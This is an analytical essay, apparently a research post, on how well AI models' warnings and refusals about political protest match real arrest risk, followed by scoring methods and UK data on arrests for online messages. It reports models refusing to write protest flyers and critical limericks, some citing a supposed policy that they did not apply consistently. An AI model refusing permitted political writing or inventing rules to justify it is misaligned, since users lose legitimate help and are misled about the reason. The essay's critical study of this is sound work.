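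Most of these answers seem more likely to reflect concern for the user than deference to the governments. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor writes that models advising against protest mostly stressed safety and legal risk, and seldom openly supported the regime. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case. Whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support a restrictive government, it answered no, nearly always citing human rights concerns. Yet it also answered that there were no good reasons to protest against authorities in any of the five restrictive countries. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless danger counted against protesting. Deference is a more plausible explanation for the two DeepSeek models' answers about China, which were always against protesting.

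So warnings were more common where repression was worse, as they should be. But this doesn't show that the difference was the right size, because the frequency of warnings is not a probability of arrest. Suppose police arrest 5% of marchers in one country and 0.05% in another. A model that mentioned risk whenever the chance of arrest exceeded 1% would mention it every time for the first country and never for the second. A model that always mentioned risk would show no difference. Either could be well calibrated if its warnings made clear how large the danger was. None of the answers quoted in the Oversight Board's report includes a numerical estimate of the danger.

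Comparing two groups also can't establish whether warnings increase with repression. Any other difference between the groups, such as how often English-language news covers their political trials, could have produced the same result. A better test would use countries across the whole range of repression, including partly free ones, with an arrest count for each.

The 133 references also may not all be warnings that a user would have seen. Most of the visible answers were a single word, so the Board drew on reasoning text, which some models write before they answer and which apps may hide or shorten. Someone who saw only "No" would have been advised against protesting without being told the danger that supposedly justified the advice, and couldn't judge whether it applied to them.

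The count probably misses other warnings, because it leaves out replies such as "Yes, but the police may detain you" and refusals that mentioned arrest. The word is also a crude marker, since a rationale could discuss prison without using it, or use it to mean the risk of unrest.

The difference in advice about protesting came mainly from three models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The others showed no meaningful gap or, in the case of Claude Opus 4, gave too few answers to tell. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of an answer against protesting were 5.5 times higher for restrictive governments. The confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 22.7, so the true ratio could be small or very large. The *p*-value was 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the legal setting had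 no effect. This result is suggestive, but it would not pass a strict correction for the six such regressions the researchers ran, which would require a *p*-value below about 0.008.

The Board also cautions that the reasons models give are not reliable explanations of their behaviour. A model may cite risk as a plausible justification for an answer that has another cause. This makes it harder to tell whether a model is responding to danger or to a government's preferences, but it matters less for calibration, which depends on the risk stated in a warning rather than why the model gave it.

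### Refusals to write flyers and poems

The most widely reported result concerns the flyers and limericks. Models refused 34% of these requests for restrictive jurisdictions and 14% for permissive ones. The regression put the odds of refusal 8.6 times higher in restrictive jurisdictions, with an interval from 2.8 to 27.1. The two percentages alone give a ratio of about 3.2:

(0.34 ÷ 0.66) ÷ (0.14 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 3.2

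The regression's figure is higher because it measures the difference within each AI model. Pooling models that refuse often with models that never refuse makes the difference look smaller. The result would still be statistically significant by a wide margin after correcting for multiple tests.

The gap was specific to political criticism. Models refused 92% of requests involving violence for restrictive jurisdictions and 94% for permissive ones. These similar rates, along with the equal rates for opinions, suggest that the models were not more cautious about every request related to restrictive jurisdictions.

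The refusal rate, however, is a poor measure of how often models gave warnings. The Board also counted flyers that praised the target and limericks that contained no criticism as refusals. Some models gave no reason for refusing, and others cited a supposed policy. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, sometimes cited a rule against flyers about any political leader, but produced them every time for Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board doesn't report how many refusals mentioned danger, so warnings could make up anything from a small minority to most of the 34%.

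The refusals that mentioned danger were vague about it. DeepSeek-V3 refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government because it could break Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly, and could create "significant safety risks" for people associated with it. The refusal didn't include how often the authorities enforce those laws or what the penalty is. Claude Opus 4 refused to write a flyer against the Chinese government partly because it could "put individuals at risk if used in certain contexts". Its refusals for permissive countries were worded similarly, though the danger there would be much smaller.

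Models generally refused to write flyers more often than limericks. Refusals based on danger to the user could reasonably follow this pattern, because a flyer is meant for use at a public gathering. But several refusals objected to political persuasion or collective action in itself, which would produce the same pattern without any estimate of that danger.

### Danger to whom?

The Oversight Board sees the gap in refusals as evidence that models extend restrictive laws beyond the countries that passed them. In its example, a group in Brisbane that wants to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia may get less help with its flyers, although the protest would be legal in Australia. The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, called the result "extended censorship by proxy" in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

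A warning that is accurate about a country can still be wrong for the person asking. Thai courts may well punish people who insult the king, but the risk of handing out a leaflet in Brisbane should be estimated from comparable Australian protests. A model that quoted the Thai risk to this user would be over-warning, perhaps by a very large factor, even if its figure for Thailand were perfect. Someone in Brisbane may still face some danger if they have relatives in China or plan to travel to Thailand, but that risk needs a separate estimate.

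However, the test didn't include the Brisbane case, because nothing in the flyer request placed the user in Australia. The request began "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the jurisdiction, so a model had good reason to suppose that the flyer was for use in Bangkok or Riyadh, where its author or readers might be in danger. Mentioning that danger would be reasonable, but refusing to help is a separate choice. The internet address may not have influenced the answers, and the researchers did not vary it to find out.

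The limerick request is a fairer test of spillover because it mentioned no protest and gave no hint that anyone would use the poem in the country concerned. Refusing it is therefore harder to defend as a judgement about the user's safety. Researchers could settle the matter by sending the same request twice, stating once that the user is in the target country and once that the user is abroad. If the warnings depend on the danger to the user, they should mostly disappear when the user is said to be abroad.

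### Taiwan and the differences between models

Taiwan is the main exception to the pattern. Freedom House rates it free, and the Board found little or no enforcement of laws against criticising authority there, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. The four with higher rates were China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, according to The New Humanitarian, as quoted by CounterVortex. Turkey, which enforces such laws, therefore ranked below Taiwan.

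The Board's table of refusal rates for Taiwan appears to have the wrong model names on six of its ten rows. Its row for Gemini 3 Flash, for example, shows refusals of 2.6% and 25%, although according to the text this model refused no flyers or limericks. The table below uses a corrected order, found by averaging the rates for the five permissive jurisdictions and comparing the result with the rates in the text. All figures combine flyers and limericks, and a dash means the Board's text gives no rate.

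| Model | Chile, Japan, UK and US | Taiwan | All permissive | All restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47.5% | 82.5% | about 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 47.5% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.2% | 42.5% | about 31% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.4% | 25.0% | 23% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.6% | 25.0% | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 5.0% | 1% | 30% |
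| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the ten models, the refusal rate was about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. The two Claude models account for roughly 60% of the difference. Some models may treat any criticism of Taiwan's government as sensitive because so much writing about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China. The Board didn't test this, and it can't fully explain the difference, because three models refused no requests about Taiwan. The danger of prosecution is a poor explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused a request for flyers against Taiwan's president, the reason quoted in the report was a rule against targeting political figures, with no mention of danger.

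Refusal rates for individual countries match the danger better at the extremes. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026) gives 45% for China, 43% for Thailand, 9% for the United States and 8% for the United Kingdom. Thailand and the United Kingdom are both monarchies, so a general reluctance to mock kings doesn't explain the gap between them. But models that judged danger well would not have refused more often for Taiwan than for Turkey. Several models also wrote flyers against Turkey's president but refused to write them against Thailand's king.

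The choice of model can affect whether a request is refused as much as the country does. For restrictive jurisdictions, refusal rates ran from zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4. The two models without a published rate must have averaged about 66%, given the overall rate of 34%. GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often in both groups of jurisdictions, so users couldn't infer from its refusals where criticism was dangerous. They also couldn't infer this from the two models that never refused. The lack of refusals doesn't show that those two models warned too little, because a model can write a flyer and add a note about the risk of arrest, and the Board didn't count such notes.

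The models differed even more on the opinion questions. Grok 4 Fast answered all 60 of its opinion questions about China, and only one answer (about 2%) favoured the authorities. Twenty of the questions were about joining a protest, so it answered that there were good reasons to protest in at least 19 cases. Neither DeepSeek model ever did. All 60 of Grok's answers about Turkey were unfavourable to the authorities, so it gave that answer every time there. People can have good reasons to do dangerous things, so these answers don't show that Grok would have called protesting safe in either country. The researchers never asked any model whether protesting was safe, so we don't know how Grok would have answered someone who was worried about arrest.

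### Other languages and newer models

Many of the people who most need these warnings would not ask in English. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Didi Tang, 2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May, that compared answers across languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. Warnings about political risk may also vary by language, so a user in Bangkok writing in Thai could get a different estimate of the danger than an English speaker would.

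The results also describe particular versions of the models in one month. Companies change their moderation policies often and without much explanation, so Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system for tracking refusals over time, which they present in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. One of their examples compares DeepSeek's responses in February and April 2025 to the same kind of request about Taiwan. The models in the Board's test have since had successors, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with them. Their refusal rates can't safely be inferred from the earlier results, because even models from the same company differed. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the flyers and limericks about restrictive countries, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

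The Associated Press emailed several AI companies about the study when it came out in July, and Tang reports that none replied immediately. The Board couldn't determine whether the differences came from training data, later training or company policy. It has asked developers to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer, and to identify the restriction and the jurisdiction. Engadget points out that the Board has no formal way to make them do so. Users wouldn't learn from such a notice how likely punishment is, but someone in Brisbane could at least see that the law in question was Thailand's.

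## How a warning in words can be scored against counted arrests

The Oversight Board's test produced no probabilities of arrest. Researchers have studied how models treat risky political acts, and have scored models' probabilities against other real outcomes. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that asks models for probabilities of arrest and scores the answers against counts of arrests or attacks.

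*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the setting, to China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the setting was China. Refusals depended more on whether a request could mobilise people than on whether it criticised the government, even for peaceful rallies in the government's favour. But these refusals also contain no probabilities to score.

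*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) comes closest to the missing test of AI warnings against arrests, although it uses American census data. The researchers described survey respondents to 17 models, obtained each model's probability that, for example, a person earned more than $50,000, and compared it with what the respondents had reported. The same method would work for arrests if someone had data on who posted or marched and what happened to them.

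### Asking for a number and for advice

A question can be scored only if it specifies the act, the person, the place, the period and the harm. "Is it dangerous to criticise the government in Turkey?" specifies little more than the place. A better question is "Of 100,000 public posts by ordinary citizens in Turkey in 2025 that criticised the president, how many led police to arrest the author within twelve months?" Cruz and colleagues also named the population in their prompts, because one estimate can't generally be calibrated for several populations.

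The format of the answer also affects calibration. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, the lowest answer above zero is 1%, which is 50 times too high for a harm that follows one post in 5,000. Asking for a number out of 100,000 avoids this. Cruz and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions were overconfident when the researchers read the probability from a choice between two lettered answers. The same models were much better calibrated when asked to state a number, though slightly worse at telling higher risks from lower ones.

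The tester would ask for advice in a separate conversation, because a number given earlier in the same conversation could influence the advice. The request would be worded as an ordinary user might put it, such as "I want to post something criticising the president. Is it safe?" Comparing the advice with the model's numerical estimate helps to locate an error. If a model estimates 20 arrests per 100,000 posts but warns of a "serious risk", the estimate may be accurate and the warning badly worded. If the estimate is also far above the counted rate, the model's information is wrong.

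The base rate needs a range because counts of arrests are seldom complete. Conflict researchers already use ranges for deaths. The UCDP dataset of armed conflict gives low, best and high figures for each event, according to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024). If it is unclear whether a person was killed or only injured or captured, the low and best figures are 0 and the high figure is 1. The three figures are identical for 76% of the 293,658 events because only one estimate was available, so a narrow range can mean that there was only one source.

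Undercounting also biases the result toward finding that models exaggerate the danger. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses ACLED's counts as the true level of conflict in 22 conflict zones, but cautions that ACLED misses more events where the media have less access. If monitors miss half of all arrests, a perfectly accurate model will appear to overstate the danger twofold.

### Scores for rare harms

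The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* – *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of cases, *fᵢ* is the stated probability for case *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose people publish 100,000 critical posts and police arrest the authors of 20 of them, a base rate of 0.02%. A model puts the risk at 5% for every post. That implies 5,000 arrests, 250 times too many. Yet its Brier score is

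(20 × 0.95² + 99,980 × 0.05²) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.0027

The exaggerated arrest forecast scores well only because almost nobody in the example is arrested and 5% is fairly close to zero. Its score makes it look about 70 times better than the forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), which scored 0.186 and did better than plain GPT-4o.

Two other measures reveal the error. One is the ratio of expected to observed harms, which is 5,000 ÷ 20 = 250. The other is the logarithmic score, for which lower is also better:

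*L* = –(1/*N*) Σ [*oᵢ* ln *fᵢ* + (1 – *oᵢ*) ln(1 – *fᵢ*)]

| Stated risk per post | Arrests implied | Expected ÷ observed | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 0.0027 | 0.0519 |
| 0.02% (correct) | 20 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |
| 0.00008% | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.0028 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes the correct forecast from one that is 250 times too low, or from a forecast of zero risk, so it is a poor way to detect under-warning about rare harms. The logarithmic score separates all four forecasts, and it is infinite if a model rules out something that then happens. The ratio is the easiest to explain, but a model can achieve a ratio of 1 without distinguishing dangerous posts from safe ones, so a good test would report both the ratio and the logarithmic score.

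Even if the count is complete, 20 arrests is a small number. If arrests occur independently, a count of 20 is compatible with an underlying average of about 12 to 31, so the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 160 to 410. The number of posts can be far more uncertain. If it could be anything from 50,000 to 1 million, the base rate is between 0.002% and 0.04%, and a stated risk of 5% is still 125 to 2,500 times too high. But a stated risk of 0.01% would fall within the range of possible base rates, so the data couldn't show that it was wrong.

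Cruz and colleagues' main measure, the expected calibration error, has a similar problem with rare harms. It sorts forecasts into ten equal bands, compares the average forecast in each band with the share of cases where the event happened, and averages the differences. Every forecast below 10% falls into the same band, and the example's 5% forecast for a 0.02% risk would be wrong by only 4.98 percentage points. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points for panels of simulated experts, which estimated an AI agent's success rate on cybersecurity tasks from the results of other agents. That is accurate enough for success rates, but an error of 1.6 points is 80 times a base rate of 0.02%.

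### The meaning of "serious risk"

Most users will see words, not a number, and the wording is the least reliable part of the test. "Serious risk" has no agreed probability and may refer to the penalty as much as to its likelihood. Someone could reasonably call a 1 in 5,000 chance of five years in prison a serious risk.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. Many people missed that the category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. Readers could similarly misread a warning that police "have arrested people for this", which tells them that arrests have happened but not how often.

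Chatbots often don't give a number when asked what a probability word means. In March 2025, for *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) simulated patients asking what words such as "rare" meant for a medical risk. ChatGPT-4o gave no number 94% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none 31% of the time. The odds of an answer without a number were 3.3 times higher for severe conditions and 4.6 times higher when the question sounded anxious. People worried about arrest may well sound anxious, so they could be less likely to get a number.

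The four chatbots then had to give a number. The table compares their average with the average from earlier studies of people and with European Commission guidance on describing side effects.

| Word | People | Four chatbots | European guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 4.2% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% | – |
| Possible | 43.3% | 30.0% | – |
| Common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 1–10% |
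| Likely | 71.9% | 69.1% | – |

An arrest rate of one per 5,000 posts would count as "rare" under the guidance. A reader who takes "rare" to mean 10% would overestimate the danger 500-fold, even though the writer followed the official definition.

"Possible" is especially hard to convert to a probability. The four chatbots' averages ran from 14% for Grok 2.0 to 56% for Gemini 2.0. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models the word without a medical context, and the models averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's readings range from 17% to 89%, and that people read the same expression as more probable when the event is a frequent one. Readings of "likely" vary less, and *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists human readings of 72% and 70%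 from two earlier studies. A tester could therefore score "you will likely be arrested" as about 70%, but any figure for "possible" or "serious risk" would be close to arbitrary.

### From a known probability to a phrase

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether models choose suitable words when they are given the probability. They created 100 imaginary predictions by combining ten likelihoods, from 5% to 95%, with ten degrees of certainty, and gave each model 100 numbers sampled from each prediction. The model had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The researchers used six contexts, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, and ten settings for the randomness of the output. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 queries to each of nine models.

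Most models were consistent, but only a few were well calibrated by the study's measure. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.96 out of 1 for choosing the same phrase when given the same input, but 0.18 for calibration. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.94 and 0.57, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 and 0.96. Giving the models the probability outright didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing words rather than reading the numbers.

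The "calibration" score in this study mainly measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities. A model also loses points for leaving phrases unused, but it could overstate every risk and still score well. A separate check against published definitions of the phrases is more relevant here. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, and those of seven other models by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point.

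Most of the nine models were small, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the strongest current models can put ordinary probabilities into words reasonably well. But even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 at describing how certain a prediction was, which matters wherever the arrest data is poor. The experiment included no likelihood below 5%, so it doesn't show how any of the models would describe 0.02%.

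Petridis and colleagues' results suggest an error in the other direction. Their models assigned higher probabilities than people do to most words, including "unlikely". If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% risk, a reader who takes the word to mean 18% will underestimate the danger. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but no single correction would fix every model's wording.

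Measuring what readers understand would be safer. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier work by Band and colleagues that treats language as calibrated if readers can make calibrated predictions from it. Testers could show a model's whole answer to people in the country concerned, ask how many of 100,000 such posts they think end in arrest, and score those estimates with the same formulas. This would also capture the effect of reassurances such as "courts rarely apply this law", which a search for alarming words would miss.

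### Alarm, reputation and knowledge of the law

Some evidence suggests that models express more concern about certain dangers than people do. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire about risk. The models' answers showed far more concern than people's about risks to morality and to health and safety, but often less concern when the questions were about taking such risks. The models were old, among them GPT-4 and Llama 2, and a rating of how risky something feels can't be checked against a frequency. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found no consistent difference between high-stakes subjects such as cancer and low-stakes ones such as restaurants, so a general tendency to exaggerate danger is only a hypothesis.

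A place's reputation may matter more. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 models whether satellite images showed any damaged buildings. When the buildings were intact and the prompt did not name the place, the models reported damage 7.4% of the time. Naming the place, where a disaster had once happened, raised the rate to 12.6%, and adding the disaster's date raised it to 21.6%. Naming a place with no well-known disaster lowered the rate to 2.5%, but made the models miss more of the real damage in other images.

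In ten of the models, the size of the effect correlated at 0.55 with how much they knew about the disaster, but at only 0.26 with its death toll. If warnings about arrest work the same way, models will overstate the danger in countries with famous crackdowns and understate it where the police are just as harsh but get less attention. Nobody has tested this for political risk. A tester could give a model the same law, number of posts and number of arrests each time and change only the country's name, with a fictional country as a control. Any change in the stated risk would then come from the name.

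Models are also more accurate about some places' laws than others, so even the claim that a law exists needs checking. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models from late 2024 about 100 everyday legal problems, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two qualified lawyers checked whether the models had summarised the relevant law correctly.

| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, crime and traffic |
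|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 41% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The size of the jurisdiction may explain part of the pattern. The models were wrong in 39% of the answers that cited Australia's national employment law, but in all 32 answers that cited the tenancy law of the state of New South Wales. Curran and colleagues suspect that training data contains less about the laws of smaller places, and they expect higher error rates in places that use less common languages. If so, a model could easily cite the wrong article of a Cambodian or Thai statute but estimate the danger well, or cite the right article but misjudge the danger, so the legal claim should be scored separately.

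### Language, repetition and web search

One question in English isn't enough to characterise a model, because its answer can depend on the language used. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes, using either Hebrew and Arabic or Turkish and Kurdish. Its estimates were 27% lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language than in the other language. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment is easy to repeat with questions about arrests.

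Language affects refusals too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often when asked about political figures in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Testers should count refusals separately. Leaving them out would score a model only on the questions it answered, and treating them as estimates of zero would be worse.

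Testers also need to repeat each question, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer word for word, the less likely it was to be wrong. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, as with DeepSeek-R1-7B's steady but badly calibrated phrases. For rare harms, the method of averaging also matters. If a model answers 0.01% nine times and 10% once, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times the typical answer. Testers should report the median, and also the spread, since a user may receive the one extreme answer.

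Many chatbots can search the web, which should help most where the danger has changed since training, but the evidence from conflict forecasting is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 forecast the number of deaths in a country over one month, with and without retrieved information.

| Country | Average error without retrieval, in deaths | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
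| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |

For Iran, the error in forecast deaths nearly halved, but the accuracy of the trend calculated from those forecasts (such as escalation or de-escalation) fell from 75% to 52%. Search could make arrest warnings worse, because it turns up reports of arrests but seldom a denominator. It could also find the count that the tester plans to use, in which case the test would measure the model's ability to look up a figure.

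### Lawyers and averages

A model's poor score is easier to interpret alongside a human score. Local lawyers could answer the same numerical question without seeing the models' answers, and testers could score both against the same arrest counts. Lawyers know the law and the police, but their clients are mostly people who got into trouble, so they too may overestimate the risk. If the lawyers' estimates were 50 times too high and a model's were 40 times too high, the model would still be over-warning, but no more than the experts a user might otherwise consult. The lawyers who check a model's legal claims should be a separate group, as the graders were in the study by Dragomir and colleagues.

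A good average score can hide large errors in individual countries. Suppose 10,000 people march in each of two countries, and police arrest 50 in the first and 1,950 in the second. A model estimates the risk of arrest at 5% in the first and 15% in the second. Those estimates imply 500 + 1,500 = 2,000 arrests, which matches the actual total, so the combined ratio of predicted to actual arrests is 1. The model also ranks the countries correctly. But it overstates the risk tenfold in the first country and understates it by almost a quarter in the second.

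Averaging the logarithms of the two ratios doesn't reliably solve this, because a tenfold overstatement and a tenfold understatement cancel out. Testers can instead average the sizes of the errors, ignoring their direction, or report each country separately. Cruz and colleagues describe a stricter form of calibration that must hold within every subgroup. For protests, this could mean checking calibration separately for citizens and foreigners, or for organisers and other marchers. But if a group has only two arrests, its true arrest rate could be anything from an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times it.

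## United Kingdom: arrests for online messages

British police make about 12,000 arrests a year under laws on offensive, threatening and false messages. Most of these arrests probably have nothing to do with politics, and the chance of arrest varies greatly between police forces. A model that quotes only the total to someone who asks whether it is safe to criticise the government online could therefore mislead them about their risk, even though the figure is true.

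### The offences

*Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, has the fullest count of these arrests. The group sent freedom of information requests about three offences to all 45 territorial police forces.

| Law | What it forbids | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Section 127, Communications Act 2003 | Sending a grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing message over a public network, or persistently using one to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety | Six months |
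| Section 1, Malicious Communications Act 1988 | Sending an indecent or grossly offensive letter or electronic message in order to cause distress or anxiety | Two years |
| Section 179, Online Safety Act 2023 | Sending a message the sender knows to be false, with intent to cause physical or psychological harm that is more than trivial | Six months |

None of the three mentions politics or criticism of the authorities, which fits with the Oversight Board classing the UK as permissive in its test of model refusals. But the wording is vague. According to an essay published by the Bar Council, which represents barristers, supporters and critics of section 127 disagree even about when it applies. The government proposed scrapping the section in February 2022 but soon dropped the plan.

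The courts have sometimes read the law more narrowly than the police. In January 2010 Paul Chambers joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport that had closed. Anti-terror police arrested him and took his phone and computer, he lost his job, and a court convicted him under section 127. The High Court quashed the conviction in 2012, ruling that a message can't be menacing if it frightens nobody who sees it. An AI answer that described only the final ruling would omit the arrest and the two and a half years it took to clear him.

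Section 179, the false communications offence, contributes few cases. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Malicious Communications Act 1988* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan reported 14 convictions for false communications in 2024 and 294 for threatening communications, a separate offence that the Online Safety Act also introduced. Before January 2024, police made arrests for threatening messages under the 1988 Act, and Big Brother Watch's count includes them. It excludes arrests under the new threats offence, so it covers a narrower range of behaviour in its last two years than in its first three.

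### The national figures

Police forces reported 62,199 arrests for 2021 to 2025, an average of about 12,400 a year, and 18,520 charges. (One chart in the report gives 18,510 charges, but the forces' figures add up to 18,520.) Courts in England and Wales recorded 12,292 convictions. Three forces, including Police Scotland, refused to supply arrest data because of the cost, and four supplied only part of it. Big Brother Watch estimates that the full total would be about 73,000 arrests if the missing areas matched the average.

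That average was 10.5 arrests per 10,000 residents over five years, or roughly 1 arrest per 5,000 residents a year. The forces counted 62,199 arrests in total, which Big Brother Watch's summary describes as 62,199 people. Devon and Cornwall Police caution that police can arrest one person for several offences, so the number of people is lower.

There was about one conviction for every five arrests. This is only a rough guide to what happens after an arrest, because the convictions come from a different source and often relate to arrests in earlier years, and some defendants reach court without being arrested. Big Brother Watch also warns against reading the figures as if they followed the same cases from arrest to conviction.

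Other official figures suggest an even lower ratio. *Police make 30 arrests a day for offensive online messages* (Attenborough, 2025), written for the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, summarises an investigation by *The Times*. According to Ministry of Justice data, courts passed 1,119 sentences under the two older laws in 2023, or one for every eleven arrests. Big Brother Watch's total works out at about 2,460 convictions a year, more than twice as many. The difference may come from counting rules, since court statistics can list each defendant once, under the most serious offence, or list every offence separately.

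*The Times* found that arrests rose from 7,734 in 2019 to 12,183 in 2023, while the number of sentences fell by almost half between 2015 and 2023. Anyone estimating the risk from court records alone would have concluded that it was falling.

Arrests then appear to have dropped, from 13,800 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, according to a *Daily Mail* count that the Free Speech Union reported. Some of this drop probably reflects a change in the law rather than in policing, because the Online Safety Act moved threatening and false messages to new offences. Cleveland Police, a force in north-east England, recorded 99 arrests under the two older laws in 2023 and 48 in 2024. Arrests for threatening or false messages fell from 68 to 7, while the rest rose from 31 to 41.

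### How many of the arrests are political

The national figures are not enough to estimate the risk of a political post, because they include neither the number of arrests over political posts nor the number of people who write them. Police told *The Times* that the offences also cover phone calls, letters, hoax emergency calls and serious domestic abuse, according to Daryo's reprint of the story, *Police make 30 arrests a day for offensive online messages* (2025).

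Devon and Cornwall Police (2026) listed 548 arrests from 2021 to 2023 by exact offence, and the list shows how broad the category is.

| Reason for arrest | Arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing content | 284 | 52% |
| Threatening message | 193 | 35% |
| Persistent nuisance | 45 | 8% |
| False message | 26 | 5% |

Even the first group is weak evidence about politics, because it covers an obscene message to a former partner as well as an insult to a minister. The list also includes arrests where the message was an additional offence and the main one could have been an assault or a burglary.

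Cleveland Police provide the best available upper limit on the political share of arrests. Of 354 arrests between 2021 and early 2025, they marked 155 (44%) as related to domestic abuse. They can't identify which arrests involved social media posts, but they marked 107 as "cyber enabled". Of those, 65 were also marked as domestic abuse, leaving 42 (12% of all arrests) that were not.

If officers applied both labels consistently, at most about 12% of Cleveland's arrests were over political posts, not counting any that were also domestic cases. The real share is probably much lower, since the 42 would also include online quarrels between neighbours, classmates and strangers. But this is one force with few arrests, and officers may not have marked every online case.

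Big Brother Watch's own case studies are similarly mixed. A man in Essex faced a charge for swearing at another man by phone and sending him a warning text, after the other man's dog fatally injured his dog. West Midlands officers told a teenager to attend an interview or face arrest over a TikTok post insulting a teacher, though she had only viewed the post. In the third case, which was political, Sussex officers visited the animal rights campaigner Anneka Svenska in July 2026 over a video about a company that breeds beagles for research. They accused her of spreading false information and suggested an online "thinking skills" course. The complaint had apparently come through Cambridgeshire Police, and police dropped the case after she and a lawyer sent that force her evidence. Police did not arrest her, so her case would not appear in the arrest count.

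The denominator needs correcting as well, because many residents never post about politics. If *s* is the political share of arrests and *q* is the share of residents who post about politics in a given year, then

annual risk for a political poster ≈ 2 per 10,000 × *s* ÷ *q*

If both shares are 12%, the two corrections cancel out and the risk is still 2 per 10,000. If 3% of arrests are political and a quarter of residents post about politics, the risk falls to 0.24 per 10,000, or about 1 in 42,000. These values of *q* are only illustrations, and finding the real one would take a survey. But the national rate is a rough upper limit on the average risk as long as the share of residents who post about politics is larger than the share of arrests that are political. That seems likely if Cleveland is at all typical.

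The calculation leaves out political posts that police pursue under other laws. Convictions for publishing statements that encourage terrorism are rare, at five a year from 2021 to 2023, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism* (2025). Arrests under public order law could add more cases, and Big Brother Watch's count of communications offences also excludes them.

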